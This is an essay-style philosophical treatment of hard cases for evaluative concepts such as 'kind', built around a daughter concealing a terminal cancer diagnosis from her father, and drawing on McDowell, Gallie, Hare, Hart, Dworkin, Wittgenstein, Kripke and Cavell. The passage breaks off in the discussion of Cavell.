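# Hard cases for evaluative concepts, and whether shared human response can ground ethical judgement

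## What is a hard case for an evaluative concept?

People use evaluative concepts, such as kind, cruel, cowardly and unjust, to judge something good or bad in some way. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgements can be correct, and about what would make them so. The problem is sharpest in hard cases, where people disagree about whether an evaluative concept applies and argument does not settle it.

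Suppose a daughter learns that her father has cancer and about three months to live. She tells him he has an infection that will pass, and she persuades his doctors not to tell him otherwise. He dies without finding out. Two family friends, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether what she did was kind. Ana thinks it was, but Ben doesn't. They agree on every other fact. The daughter acted out of love and had nothing to gain. Her father never said whether he would want to know. He was calm to the end, and he spent some of his last weeks planning a journey he would never make. The truth would have distressed him badly at first, and then he would have borne it.

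Families of cancer patients do face this choice. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 41 relatives of cancer patients in Jiangsu, China. One relative's father had about six months to live. The family told him that treatment still offered hope and asked the physician to tell him more success stories. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which about 90% of Chinese cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while half of the family members chose to conceal it. *Communication issues between caregivers and patients with concealment of advanced-stage cancer* (Wattanapisit, Wattanapisit and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten caregivers in southern Thailand who were hiding advanced cancer from a relative. Most were daughters or wives, and they generally thought concealment was right, though one described her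 guilt. Palliative care specialists often regard such concealment as a failure of communication.

In real cases, people who disagree about concealing bad news from a patient usually also disagree about the effects of doing so. In *The sky on our shoulders*, a study of families living with advanced lung cancer, one caregiver's mother blamed those who had told the patient, because she feared he could not cope. Her objection was partly a prediction, which could be wrong. The Thai caregivers also expected the truth to bring on despair and decline, but the research Wattanapisit and colleagues cite is inconclusive on whether bad news lowers patients' quality of life. Ana and Ben agree about the effects and disagree only about whether the act was kind.

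The philosopher John McDowell made hard cases part of this debate in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He says a concept has hard cases when applying it leads to "disagreements which resist resolution by argument". Someone who is convinced of being right, but whose reasons have failed to win agreement, ends up saying "You simply aren't seeing it" or "But don't you see?"

Ana and Ben can argue for some time before that moment. Ana says that being kind involves sparing people a fear that can do them no good. Ben answers that it involves attending to the person, and that the daughter managed her father as one manages a child. He points to the journey her father planned. McDowell allows that a skilful description of a case, or a general remark about the point of the concept, can sometimes bring another person to see the case differently, and that seeing a case rightly may take effort. But none of this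 compels agreement as a proof does. Ana can grant that the father planned his journey in ignorance and that this was sad, and still call the lie kind without contradicting herself.

### Thick and thin concepts, and two views of moral judgement

*Kind* is a thick concept, meaning that it carries substantial description as well as evaluation. The term goes back to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling an act selfish criticises it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a bad act is selfish only if the agent also puts herself before others to some degree. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, a man who calls a woman courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. *Good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong* are thin concepts, so someone who hears only that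 an act was wrong learns very little about what happened.

The descriptive side of a thick concept limits what people can seriously dispute. If the daughter had lied to stop her father changing his will, Ana would have no serious argument.

The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it correctly applies. Ana places the daughter's lie in the extension of *kind*, and Ben leaves it out. That extension may exclude some things that people call kind and include some that nobody does. In a hard case, it is uncertain if there is a correct answer about whether the concept applies.

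Philosophers disagree about what Ana and Ben are doing when they disagree. Cognitivists hold that ethical judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. On their view, Ana believes something about the lie that Ben believes is false, and they cannot both be right. Non-cognitivists hold that such judgements chiefly express attitudes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes as closer to desire, approval or disapproval than to belief. For them, Ana is for the lie and Ben is against it, and their attitudes clash much as two plans can. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 69% of the 1,636 who answered this question accepted or leaned towards cognitivism, and 21% towards non-cognitivism.

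A hard case does not decide between cognitivism and non-cognitivism. A cognitivist can say that one party has missed something, while a non-cognitivist can say that no relevant facts remain to be found and the parties differ only in their attitudes, which would explain why argument stops where it does.

### Disagreements that only look like hard cases

Many stubborn disagreements have a simpler explanation, often that somebody lacks a fact. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a picture was painted in oils or in tempera. Both know what the words mean, and examining the paint would settle the matter. If nobody can examine it, they may argue for years because they lack evidence.

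Vagueness can also cause disagreement. One friend might call a man of 180 centimetres tall, while another says he is not quite tall. The word has no sharp boundary and the man is near where one would be, so either friend could settle for "tallish". But neither Ana nor Ben would accept "kindish" as the truth about the lie, because she thinks it is plainly an example of kindness and he thinks it is plainly something else.

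A conflict between two values is harder to distinguish from a hard case. Suppose a will leaves a house to a sister, and the executor knows that giving it to her will break the heart of her brother, who has always lived there. Two onlookers may agree that letting him stay would be kind and that giving her the house would be fair, but disagree about which the executor should do. They agree about how each concept applies, so this is not a hard case for either one.

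This line can move, though, on McDowell's own account of kindness. He argues that if a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, then kindness cannot be a mere tendency to be gentle with people's feelings. A kind person must also notice when someone's right is what matters. An onlooker who thinks this way may deny that letting the brother stay would be kind at all, and a dispute about which value should prevail then becomes a dispute about what kindness is. Ben may be reasoning this way about a father's right to know that he is dying. It helps to ask which sentence the two parties are disputing, and to expect the answer to change during a conversation.

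Sometimes people seem to disagree only because they are using one word in two senses. A man makes dull, slick sculptures for a living. One visitor to his studio calls him an artist, meaning that sculpture is his trade. Another says he is no artist, meaning that he falls short of what an artist should be. Once they explain what they mean, they may find that they agree about him completely. Ana and Ben can also explain what they mean, but they will still disagree. If Ana meant only that the daughter had good intentions, Ben would agree. But she means that the lie itself was a kind thing to do, and he denies that.

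Finally, people can differ in taste. Two people share a curry, and one likes it while the other doesn't. Neither has to think that the other has missed something about the curry. Ana and Ben don't treat their disagreement this way, since each thinks the other has misjudged what the daughter did. Some philosophers nevertheless think that ethical disagreement is fundamentally like a difference of taste, with nobody at fault.

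### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

More than twenty years before McDowell's paper, Gallie (1956) described in *Essentially Contested Concepts* a group of concepts whose users never stop disputing them. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. He observed that when such a dispute drags on in practical life, people usually put it down to clashing interests or tastes and dismiss the arguments on each side as rationalisation. He thought this was sometimes a mistake, because some disputes that no argument can resolve are "perfectly genuine", and the parties support them with respectable arguments and evidence.

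To show how that could be, he invented a sport. It resembles skittles, but each team bowls in its own style, relying on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. Nobody adds up points, and there are no official judges and no end-of-season winner. The champions are the team that plays the game best. Each team has loyal supporters who call it the champions, while floating supporters drift towards whichever side impresses them. At any time, one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams can admit this and still insist that their own side are the true champions, because they think it plays best.

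Gallie drew seven conditions from the example, and he tested them on democracy among other concepts.

| Condition | The championship | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| The concept credits a valued achievement | The champions play the game best | Calling an arrangement democratic usually commends it |
| The achievement is complex, though people value it as a whole | Every throw has some speed, direction, height, swerve or spin | It includes the power to remove governments, equal access to office and active participation |
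| People can rank its parts in different orders | One team puts speed first, another direction | One party stresses elections, another participation |
| Changing circumstances alter it in ways nobody can predict | A new alley or a different light calls for different play | Targets rise and fall with what is politically possible |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Supporters try to convert one another | Rival movements use the word against each other |
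| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | Every style descends from one admired team or tradition | All look back to a long tradition of revolt and reform against inequality |
| Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement | Rivalry improves every team's bowling | Gallie leaves this open |

The last two conditions answer the objection that the teams are not really rivals, because one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and only the shared word "champions" makes them think they are playing the same game. Their case would then be like the sculptor's. Gallie replies that the teams do compete for one title if they all learned the game from the same exemplar and have weighed its merits differently. He concedes that the facts of a particular case may defeat this defence of a contested concept.

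Gallie's account of how people change sides bears directly on Ana and Ben. In his example, a wavering supporter of one team watches a brilliant display by another and goes over to it. Firmer supporters stay with their team, but the display shakes them a little, and they recognise that their team now has a challenge to answer. Gallie concludes that an argument can have force even for people it does not convert, and that the waverer's change of mind can be reasonable given what he already valued. Some conversions are therefore more rational than others, even though no general principle determines which team is best.

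*Kind* fits Gallie's account only in part. It has several elements, among them comfort, attention to what a person wants and respect for what he can bear, and Ana and Ben rank these differently. But it is hard to name a historical exemplar of kindness that both of them acknowledge, or to believe that kindness flourishes because people compete to be called kind. *Cruel* and *cowardly* do not credit an achievement at all, so they fall outside the group as Gallie words it. Gallie also writes about concepts whose general use is in dispute, whereas people can agree about kindness nearly all the time and still disagree about whether a particular lie at a bedside is kind.

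Gallie did not say how far his idea applied to ethics. He noted that moral philosophers commonly suppose that reasonable people with the same facts will agree about what is good in the central moral sense. Against this, he described a husband whom one speaker calls good. Another speaker concedes that the man was faithful, sober, hard-working and never violent, then adds a reservation. Gallie said he had yet to read a moral philosopher who took this difficulty seriously. Gallie's idea has since spread well beyond philosophy. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) applies it to medicine and argues that the many rival definitions of professionalism are no sign of failure.

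### Contestability outside ethics

If only evaluative concepts were endlessly disputed, one might suspect that evaluation caused the disputes. Gallie came close to saying so, suspecting that no purely descriptive concept would be at once complex, open to different rankings of its parts, and unpredictable in how it develops.

Pekka Väyrynen, a philosopher at Leeds, disagrees. In *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* (2014), he finds several descriptive concepts with all three features. His main example is *painful*. If one day brings long stretches of mild pain and another brings short bursts of severe pain, which day is more painful depends on how much weight intensity has against duration. People can coherently weigh them differently, and nobody can say in advance what a new situation will add. He finds the same pattern in *money*, which economists define as a medium of exchange, a unit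 of account and a store of value. Something can serve one of these functions without serving the others. *Species* is another example. Coyotes and wolves can interbreed yet count as different species, while many organisms that reproduce asexually count as members of a single species. He argues that these concepts all have several dimensions and do not fix how to combine them. Many evaluative concepts also have several dimensions, and that is enough to explain much of the dispute over them.

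One could object that *painful* is evaluative because pain is bad. Väyrynen answers that someone who denied that a painful experience was thereby bad might be mistaken, but would not have misunderstood the word. This is a demanding standard for what counts as evaluative, and he argues elsewhere that even *cruel*, *selfish* and *courageous* do not meet it. A reader with a looser standard may still count *painful* as evaluative. It would be much harder to argue that *money* is evaluative, and one good counterexample is enough to refute Gallie's suspicion.

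People can get stuck in a similar way over wolves and money, so Ana and Ben's failure to settle their dispute does not show that it is only a matter of values. Nor does it show that one of them is right. Disputes about descriptive words often end when the speakers settle on a standard for the purpose at hand, as cooks in a contest might agree to call only the hottest dishes spicy. Väyrynen treats many disputes, including some about justice, as partly about how to use a word in a given setting. Ana and Ben could likewise agree to count only motives for the rest of the evening. Ben would then say that what the daughter did was kind in that sense, but he would still think that Ana was wrong about it.

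Agreement on a standard does not always make it a good one. Väyrynen remarks that if two people discussing international development decide that anyone with a thousand dollars to spare is rich, others can criticise them on the basis of many kinds of facts. One way of weighing the dimensions can be better than another, sometimes objectively, given the question people are trying to answer.

Perhaps something similar holds for kindness, but Ana and Ben have no agreed question to appeal to, and each has already heard everything the other has to say. McDowell thought that one of them could be correct even without a general formula for kindness, so they need not simply decide what to call the lie. If he was right, it must be possible to explain how there is still something for Ana or Ben to be right about after they have run out of arguments.

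## Must a judgement either follow from a formula or be a free decision?

McDowell sets out and rejects an argument that may seem to show that, if a case is truly hard, there is nothing for either Ana or Ben to be right about. The argument is a dilemma, a choice between two options called horns. Applied to Ana, it runs as follows.

1. Ana believes that she is applying *kind* correctly, in the same way as she always has, but her arguments don't persuade Ben.
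2. Anyone who applies a concept in the same way from case to case must be following a formula, a general statement of when the concept applies, from which one could deduce the verdict on each case.
3. Either there is such a formula for *kind* as Ana uses it, or there isn't.
4. If there is, Ana could in principle state it and turn her argument into a proof. If Ben still refused to accept the formula, he would show that he used the word differently, so the two of them would not really be disagreeing.
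5. If there isn't, Ana is under an illusion when she thinks she is applying the concept correctly. She has nothing to find out, and can only decide what to say.
6. So either the case is not truly hard, or it has no correct answer.

Step 2 is the deductive paradigm, which McDowell calls a prejudice. Step 4 is the view that a judgement follows from a formula, and step 5 is the view that it is a free decision. Both views have had able defenders.

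### Looking for a formula

Ana might begin by saying that an act is kind if someone does it out of concern for another person and it spares that person distress. The daughter's lie meets both conditions, but so does an act Ana would never call kind. A man's brother, who has gone two weeks without a drink, is shaking and pleading for one. The man can't bear to watch, so he pours his brother a whisky. Ana therefore adds that a kind act must not harm the person it spares.

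Ben can accept this formula and still deny that the lie was kind. He thinks the daughter harmed her father, who lost the chance to spend his last weeks knowing they were his last. Ana thinks he came to no harm, because he was calm to the end. They now disagree about *harm* instead of *kind*.

Ana could try to define harm more plainly, as injury, illness or any distress greater than the distress spared. The lie then counts as kind again. Ben replies with another case, in which a husband burns letters from his wife's estranged sister asking to make peace, because reading them would upset his wife. He acts out of concern, and since his wife never finds out, she suffers no injury, illness or distress. Ana agrees that this wasn't kind, and adds that a kind person doesn't hide from people what they have a right to know. But she and Ben also disagree about whether the father had a right to know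 that he was dying.

McDowell says in a footnote that any formula that general considerations recommend will "employ terms which themselves give rise to hard cases". He also follows Aristotle in thinking that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However carefully people draft a code of conduct, they will meet cases in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong, even though they haven't changed their minds about anything.

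A few failed drafts don't prove that every draft would fail. A formula with no evaluative words might escape McDowell's objection, though philosophers who think that evaluative concepts are shapeless deny that anyone could write one. It also doesn't count for much that Ana can't state her formula. In *The Language of Morals*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1952) pointed out that trappers know exactly where to set their traps but often can't explain why they chose a particular place. Drivers know when to change gear without being able to state the principle. Ana may likewise know more about kindness than she can say.

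But someone could check a trapper's rule by following him for a season, guessing the rule, setting traps by it and counting the animals caught. The count would show whether the guess was good, whatever the trapper thought of it. People can test a formula for kindness only by asking whether it gives the right verdicts on particular acts, and Ana and Ben would test it against opposite verdicts on the lie.

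A defender of the formula horn could also improve on step 4. Two lawyers can share the concept of theft and argue about its definition, so Ben might reject Ana's formula because he is wrong about what kindness is, not because he uses *kind* in a different sense. This is a more plausible account of their quarrel, but Ana can no longer dismiss Ben as talking about something else. She has to show that her formula is correct, and to do that she will need to appeal to particular cases, eventually including the one she was trying to settle.

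The most ambitious formulas come from philosophers who want a decision procedure for ethics, a method that would answer every question about what to do. Utilitarians offer the best-known one, which is to do whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It is attractive because anyone can check the reasoning and nobody can win an argument by claiming to see something that others miss. A utilitarian who considered only the father's feelings would approve of the lie, since it spared him a bad time and caused him no distress.

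Ben could accept that calculation and still say that the lie wasn't kind. The utilitarian may answer that what matters is whether the daughter should have told it, not what to call it. That question is a reasonable one to care about, but it replaces a question about a thick concept with one about a thin concept, and leaves *kind* without a formula. McDowell suspects that discomfort at having no decision procedure is part of why people feel that something like utilitarianism must be right. Even if he is correct, their view could still be true.

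### Deciding what to say

Hare does not think that principles can settle every case, however well people have learned them. Suppose a learner driver has been taught always to signal before slowing down. A child leaps in front of the car, and the driver keeps both hands on the wheel and doesn't signal. From then on, the driver accepts the principle with an exception for emergencies. Hare calls this a decision of principle. It concerns one case but changes the principle for every case like it. He thinks that making a value judgement is making a decision of this sort.

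He also imagines a clairvoyant who knows every effect of every act open to him but has no principles. The clairvoyant can still choose, and if he can say which effects made him choose as he did, his choice isn't arbitrary and he has begun to form a principle. Ana and Ben are in much the same position, because they know what the lie did and still have to judge it. On a view like Hare's, Ana's verdict commits her to approving of such lies whenever the circumstances are the same, including when she is the one who is dying, and Ben declines to make that commitment.

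Hare considers the objection that such decisions rest on nothing. To justify an act completely, he says, a person would cite its effects, the principles behind it and the effects of following those principles, until she had described a whole way of life. If somebody then asked why he should live like that, she could tell him nothing more, and he would have to decide for himself. Hare thinks it would be a mistake to call his decision arbitrary, because he would have considered everything on which he could base it.

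This clears both Ana and Ben of acting on a whim. They can each consider everything and reach opposite decisions, and Hare's account gives neither any further way to be wrong. That seems harder to accept for the learner driver. A driver who decided that signalling mattered more than avoiding the child would surely have made a mistake. Hare says that learners soon discover which of their decisions were right, partly because the instructor tells them and partly because they see the effects and resolve not to cause them again. But Ana and Ben have no instructor, and they have already seen the effects.

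Hare later moved towards the view that moral judgements follow from a formula. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that people who thought fully rationally about moral questions would have to be utilitarians.

In his lecture *Existentialism is a Humanism*, the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) gave the best-known example of a choice that no principle can settle. During the German occupation of France, a pupil asked him whether to leave for England to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother. The pupil's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. His father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived alone with her son, who was her only consolation. By staying he would certainly help one person, whereas if he left to fight for a nation, he might spend the war waiting in a Spanish camp or filling in forms.

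Sartre argues that no moral doctrine could tell his student what to do. Christians say that he should love his neighbour and choose the harder path, but he doesn't know which path is harder, or whether he owes more to his mother or to his fellow fighters. Kant's followers say that he should treat people as ends and not as means. If he stayed with his mother, he would risk treating those fighting on his behalf as means, and if he left to fight, he would risk treating her as one. He can't consult his feelings either, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Asking for advice wouldn't help, since people choose advisers whose answers they can more or less predict. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose". He compares moral choice to painting, where nobody blames an artist for failing to follow rules laid down in advance.

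The young man's problem, like the executor's problem with the house, is a conflict between values, not a hard case. But Sartre reasons, as in step 5 of the dilemma, that since no rule gives the answer, the young man has to invent one.

Sartre's example may also count against his own view. The young man is torn because his mother's despair and the fight against the occupation both matter, and he didn't choose that they should. If they mattered only because he chose them, he could end his difficulty by deciding that one of them didn't. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a version of this objection. It doesn't settle whether either choice was correct, but it suggests that the young man recognised that both mattered before he chose between them.

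### Vehicles in the park

Judges face a similar problem when they have to apply a general word to a case that nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids driving a car there, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Judges can't deduce the answer from the rule in those cases.

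Hart called this feature of rules their open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). More careful drafting can reduce the problem but not remove it, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts or settle what they want in situations they haven't imagined. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars in, but they hadn't decided whether a little quiet mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so a judge has to decide. Guidelines on interpretation don't solve the problem, because they too contain general words that somebody has to interpret, as Ana found with *harm*.

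Hart therefore held that judges have discretion in such cases, though not to rule as they please. A judge should ask whether the toy car is enough like an ordinary car in the respects that matter, and the arguments for an answer can be rational without being conclusive. He still thought the judge's conclusion was "in effect a choice". For instance, he denied that there was one uniquely correct answer when an official has to fix a fair rate for an industry to charge.

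The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's example of a truck in perfect working order that people want to use as a war memorial. Everyone would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, people may need more than the words of a formula to reach a verdict, even in a case that looks easy.

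The best-known reply to Hart came from Ronald Dworkin, whose *Hard Cases* (1975) McDowell cites. One of Dworkin's examples was an English lawsuit, *Spartan Steel v. Martin*. Workmen had cut a power cable, and a factory lost money while it had no electricity. No established rule settled whether the factory's owners could recover losses that didn't come from physical damage, so on Hart's view the judges had to make new law. Dworkin objected that they would then be inventing a liability after the event and imposing it on people who had broken no existing rule.

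Dworkin thought judges should instead try to discover what rights the parties already had. In his view, the law includes principles as well as rules. A principle counts for or against a verdict without settling it, so a judge has to weigh the principles on each side. To show what this would involve, Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers. Hercules works out which principles best justify the whole body of statutes, precedents and constitutional arrangements, and applies them to the case. No real judge could do this, but Dworkin thought real judges could still get the answer right or wrong.

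Dworkin also compared judging to writing a chain novel, in which each person writes a chapter and passes the book on. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) explains that an author who receives a half-written romance can't turn it into science fiction. But she still has to write a new chapter, the one that makes the whole novel as good as it can be.

This is close to what McDowell wants for kindness, since a verdict can be correct even though nobody can deduce it from a formula. Dworkin could point out that lawyers and judges argue as if hard cases had right answers, but this is only weak evidence, because English courts, as Hart observed, often deny making law even when they are making it. Dworkin also needs one way of weighing the principles to be better than the others. Two judges might accept the same principles and weigh them differently, as Ana and Ben do with comfort and respect.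 Anyone who doubts that Ana or Ben can be right will probably have the same doubt about the judges.

Dworkin's approach is not obviously fairer to the losing party, either. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart* remarks that people trying to obey the law may be just as much in the dark when judges rely on principles as when they make up new law. Legal philosophers still disagree about whether Hart's followers have answered Dworkin's argument from principles. Mitchell Berman, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* (2024), reports that most think they have, but argues that they haven't. He proposes a compromise in which a legal community's practices create principles of different weights, which combine to help determine the rules. He keeps Hart's idea that law comes from what people do and think, but rejects the idea that every rule must pass a test laid down by a more basic one.

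### A judge must rule, but a friend need not

The comparison with law can make free decision seem a better account of hard cases than it is. A court must rule even when the arguments are evenly matched, so a judge might have to decide a case even if the law contained no answer. McDowell asks why people would not abandon a practice as fraudulent if it gave them nothing to be right about, and replies that sometimes, as in a lawsuit, "something may need to be said".

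Ana and Ben can stop arguing, or describe what the daughter did without calling it kind or unkind. If Ana thought she was only deciding how to use a word, she would have little reason to keep pressing Ben. She presses him because she thinks he has missed something. She could be wrong, but the view that her judgement is a free decision doesn't explain why she cares.

The daughter was closer to a judge's position because she had to tell her father something, just as Sartre's pupil had to go or stay. But both had to decide what to do, not whether a particular concept applied.

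A judge's ruling is also final in a way that Ana's opinion is not. Hart describes a game in which the official scorer's record stands even if he awards a run when the batsman never moved. The scorer has still made a mistake, because the scoring rule hasn't changed. Hart contrasts this with "scorer's discretion", a game whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Kindness has no official scorer, so if Ana announced that the lie was kind, Ben would have no reason to accept her ruling. Ana herself might later decide that she had been wrong. That is hard to explain if her first verdict was only a free decision, because she could then make a new decision but couldn't discover that the old one was mistaken.

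### What both horns assume

People who look for a formula and people who settle for a decision usually agree on step 2. The first group is confident that some judgements about kindness are correct, and infers that they must follow from a formula. The second group sees no formula, and infers that nothing is correct until somebody decides. Hare comes close to stating the shared assumption when he says that people can verify an "ought" sentence only by referring to a standard or set of principles that they have accepted by their own decision.

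This assumption is attractive for a good reason. Applying a concept consistently means treating like cases alike, but any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. The daughter's lie resembles both a comforting word to a frightened man and the husband's burning of the letters. A formula would settle which resemblance mattered. Without one, it seems Ana could call almost anything kind and say she was using the word as before. Anyone who gives up the formula has to explain how she could be wrong about that.

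Hart rejected a similar dilemma about rules. Some sceptics think that if rules don't bind judges completely, there are no rules, only patterns in what judges do. Hart replied that "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule". In his example, someone who has promised to visit a friend stays with a person who is dangerously ill instead. People accept this as a good reason for breaking the promise. There is still a rule that they should keep their promises, even though nobody could list all the exceptions.

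But Hart still thought that judges had to choose when a rule didn't settle a case. McDowell thinks that a person can be correct even then. He claims only that the lack of a formula doesn't show that there is no right answer about what someone should do, so he can allow that some hard cases have none. His argument comes from Wittgenstein, who doubted that a formula alone could ensure that people continued a series correctly, even when they were only adding two each time.

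## What keeps anyone applying a concept in the same way?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil whose teacher tells him to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil thinks he is carrying on as before. From the start, he has understood "keep adding 2" the way other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that".

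Wittgenstein doesn't dispute that the pupil should have written 1002, but he asks what makes 1002 correct. If a formula can't settle that even in arithmetic, then a formula for *kind* wouldn't give the people who demand one what they want.

### Why the formula doesn't settle it

The teacher could begin by pointing to the 500 numbers the pupil has already written, but they fit his rule as well as hers, because the two rules agree up to 1000. Longer lessons wouldn't remove the problem, because lessons can cover only part of a series that never ends. If she had taken him up to 5000, he could still have gone astray after that.

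She could then remind him that the formula for the nth number in the series is 2n, so the 501st is 1002. But the pupil may have been thinking of "2n" all along, and taking it to mean twice n up to the 500th number and 4n − 1000 after that, which gives 1004 for the 501st and 1008 for the 502nd. That is a bizarre way to take "2n", but the formula is only marks on paper, and he can't use it without taking it in some way.

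So she gives him a rule for reading the formula: double n in the same way every time, however large n is. He now has to interpret "in the same way", and as he understands it, he has obeyed. Julian Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, explains why more rules can't help. An interpretation only replaces one expression of a rule with another. If people always needed an interpretation before they could follow a rule, they would need a second one to follow the first, and so on, and they could never follow any rule.

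McDowell argues that a teacher gains no extra confidence in a pupil's grasp of "add 2" by supposing, as is tempting, that the pupil has more than words in his mind, perhaps a kind of mental mechanism that produces the right number unless he is tired or distracted. The evidence for such a mechanism is always limited. The pupil may say that he is adding 2 each time, but he has still written only finitely many numbers, and if he then writes 1004 after 1000, it will turn out that he never had the right mechanism.

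Being sure that you know your own mind doesn't guarantee that you will apply a concept as others do. The pupil could have said that he knew his own mind when he reached 998, and at 1000 it would have seemed to him that everybody else had gone wrong.

A scientist who studied the pupil's brain might have good grounds for predicting that the pupil would write 1002. McDowell grants this, but he thinks the teacher expects something more. He imagines a person who writes 1002 and 1004 but feels cut off from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from reason, and no longer sees the numbers as going on in the same way. The teacher is confident that this won't happen to the pupil, and a prediction of what the pupil will write doesn't cover that expectation.

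McDowell thinks teachers are right to expect 1002. He wants to know what their confidence is based on, if not a hidden mechanism.

### Kripke's quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the example into a sceptical puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the book as the most widely discussed commentary on this part of Wittgenstein's work. Suppose that Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should answer 5 if she still means by "plus" what she has always meant. He suggests that she has always meant *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

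| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Ana has only ever done sums like the first three, so her record fits both rules and endless others. Adam Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* lists three of these others, which give 6, 7 and 8 where quus gives 5.

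The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125, but doubts that 125 fits what Ana used to mean. He allows her a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind, so she can't reply that some fact settles what she meant but she has forgotten it. If she still can't find a fact that made her mean plus, he concludes that there isn't one.

Ana might say that she learned a general method. To add two heaps of marbles, she pushes them together and counts them all. The sceptic replies that "count", like the pupil's "2n", can be understood in another way. She may have meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5.

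A more promising answer is that Ana meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum, even for numbers she had never come across. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She isn't disposed to give any answer for those, so a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers would fit all her dispositions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn compared her to a glass that would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before getting there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same sort of thing on Alpha Centauri, whereas Ana might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she would also outplay Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't mean that she has the potential to become world champion.

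Dispositions also include bad habits. A man who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, then 28 is correct for him. Even a complete account of what Ana would say also seems to leave out what she should say. Philosophers have refined the dispositional answer to meet these objections, but they disagree about whether any version succeeds.

David Lewis instead thought that Ana meant plus because adding is more natural than quadding, which involves doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Critics answer that Ana knows straight away that 125 fits what she meant, without working it out from a theory about which operations are natural.

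The sceptic's argument seems to imply that nobody ever means anything by a word. Kripke called this "insane and intolerable", and described a way to avoid it while conceding that no fact about Ana makes her mean plus. Other people may still say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. This way of talking is useful, for instance when a customer wants five apples and needs a grocer who counts the same way. Kripke endorsed neither the puzzle nor this solution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

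McDowell thinks the puzzle depends on the sceptic's mistaken assumption that whatever was in Ana's mind needed an interpretation before it could favour 125 over 5. He takes the regress of interpretations to show that, since people do follow rules, they must be able to follow some of them without interpreting anything. Someone who grew up among signposts sees which way to go without first working out what the piece of wood means. Similarly, once Ana had learned to add, she could simply mean addition by "plus". McDowell also rejects the view that the correct answer is whichever one most people would give, because he thinks it destroys the idea of meaning something by a word.

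Marie McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, doubts that McDowell has escaped the view he rejects. He holds that once someone understands a series, every later number she should write is completely settled. McGinn asks how this differs from supposing that the whole future use of a word is somehow already present in the mind. McDowell answers that signposts have a meaning only because people have a custom of using them, and only people who have learned the custom can follow them. On the view he rejects, anyone could see what a rule required, even without training. McGinn isn't satisfied, and she points to Wittgenstein's example of someone who pictures a cube on hearing the word "cube". Wittgenstein says the picture seems to force one use of the word on us only because no other use occurred to us.

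For his argument about hard cases, however, McDowell needs only the claim that past use, formulas and mental mechanisms don't explain what makes one way of continuing to apply a concept correct. Kripke's sceptic would also accept that claim.

### Cavell's whirl of organism, and vertigo

Real pupils almost never write 1004, so something must keep people applying a rule in the same way. McDowell takes his account of what does this from a passage in Stanley Cavell's *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1969). Cavell observes that people learn words in a few settings and then expect one another to use them in new ones. A child who learns "deep" at a swimming pool will soon understand talk of a deep sleep. Nothing guarantees that she will do this, or that others will follow her when she does. Cavell says that neither a book of rules nor a grasp of universals, the abstract properties that some philosophers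 since Plato have taken general words to stand for, would guarantee it.

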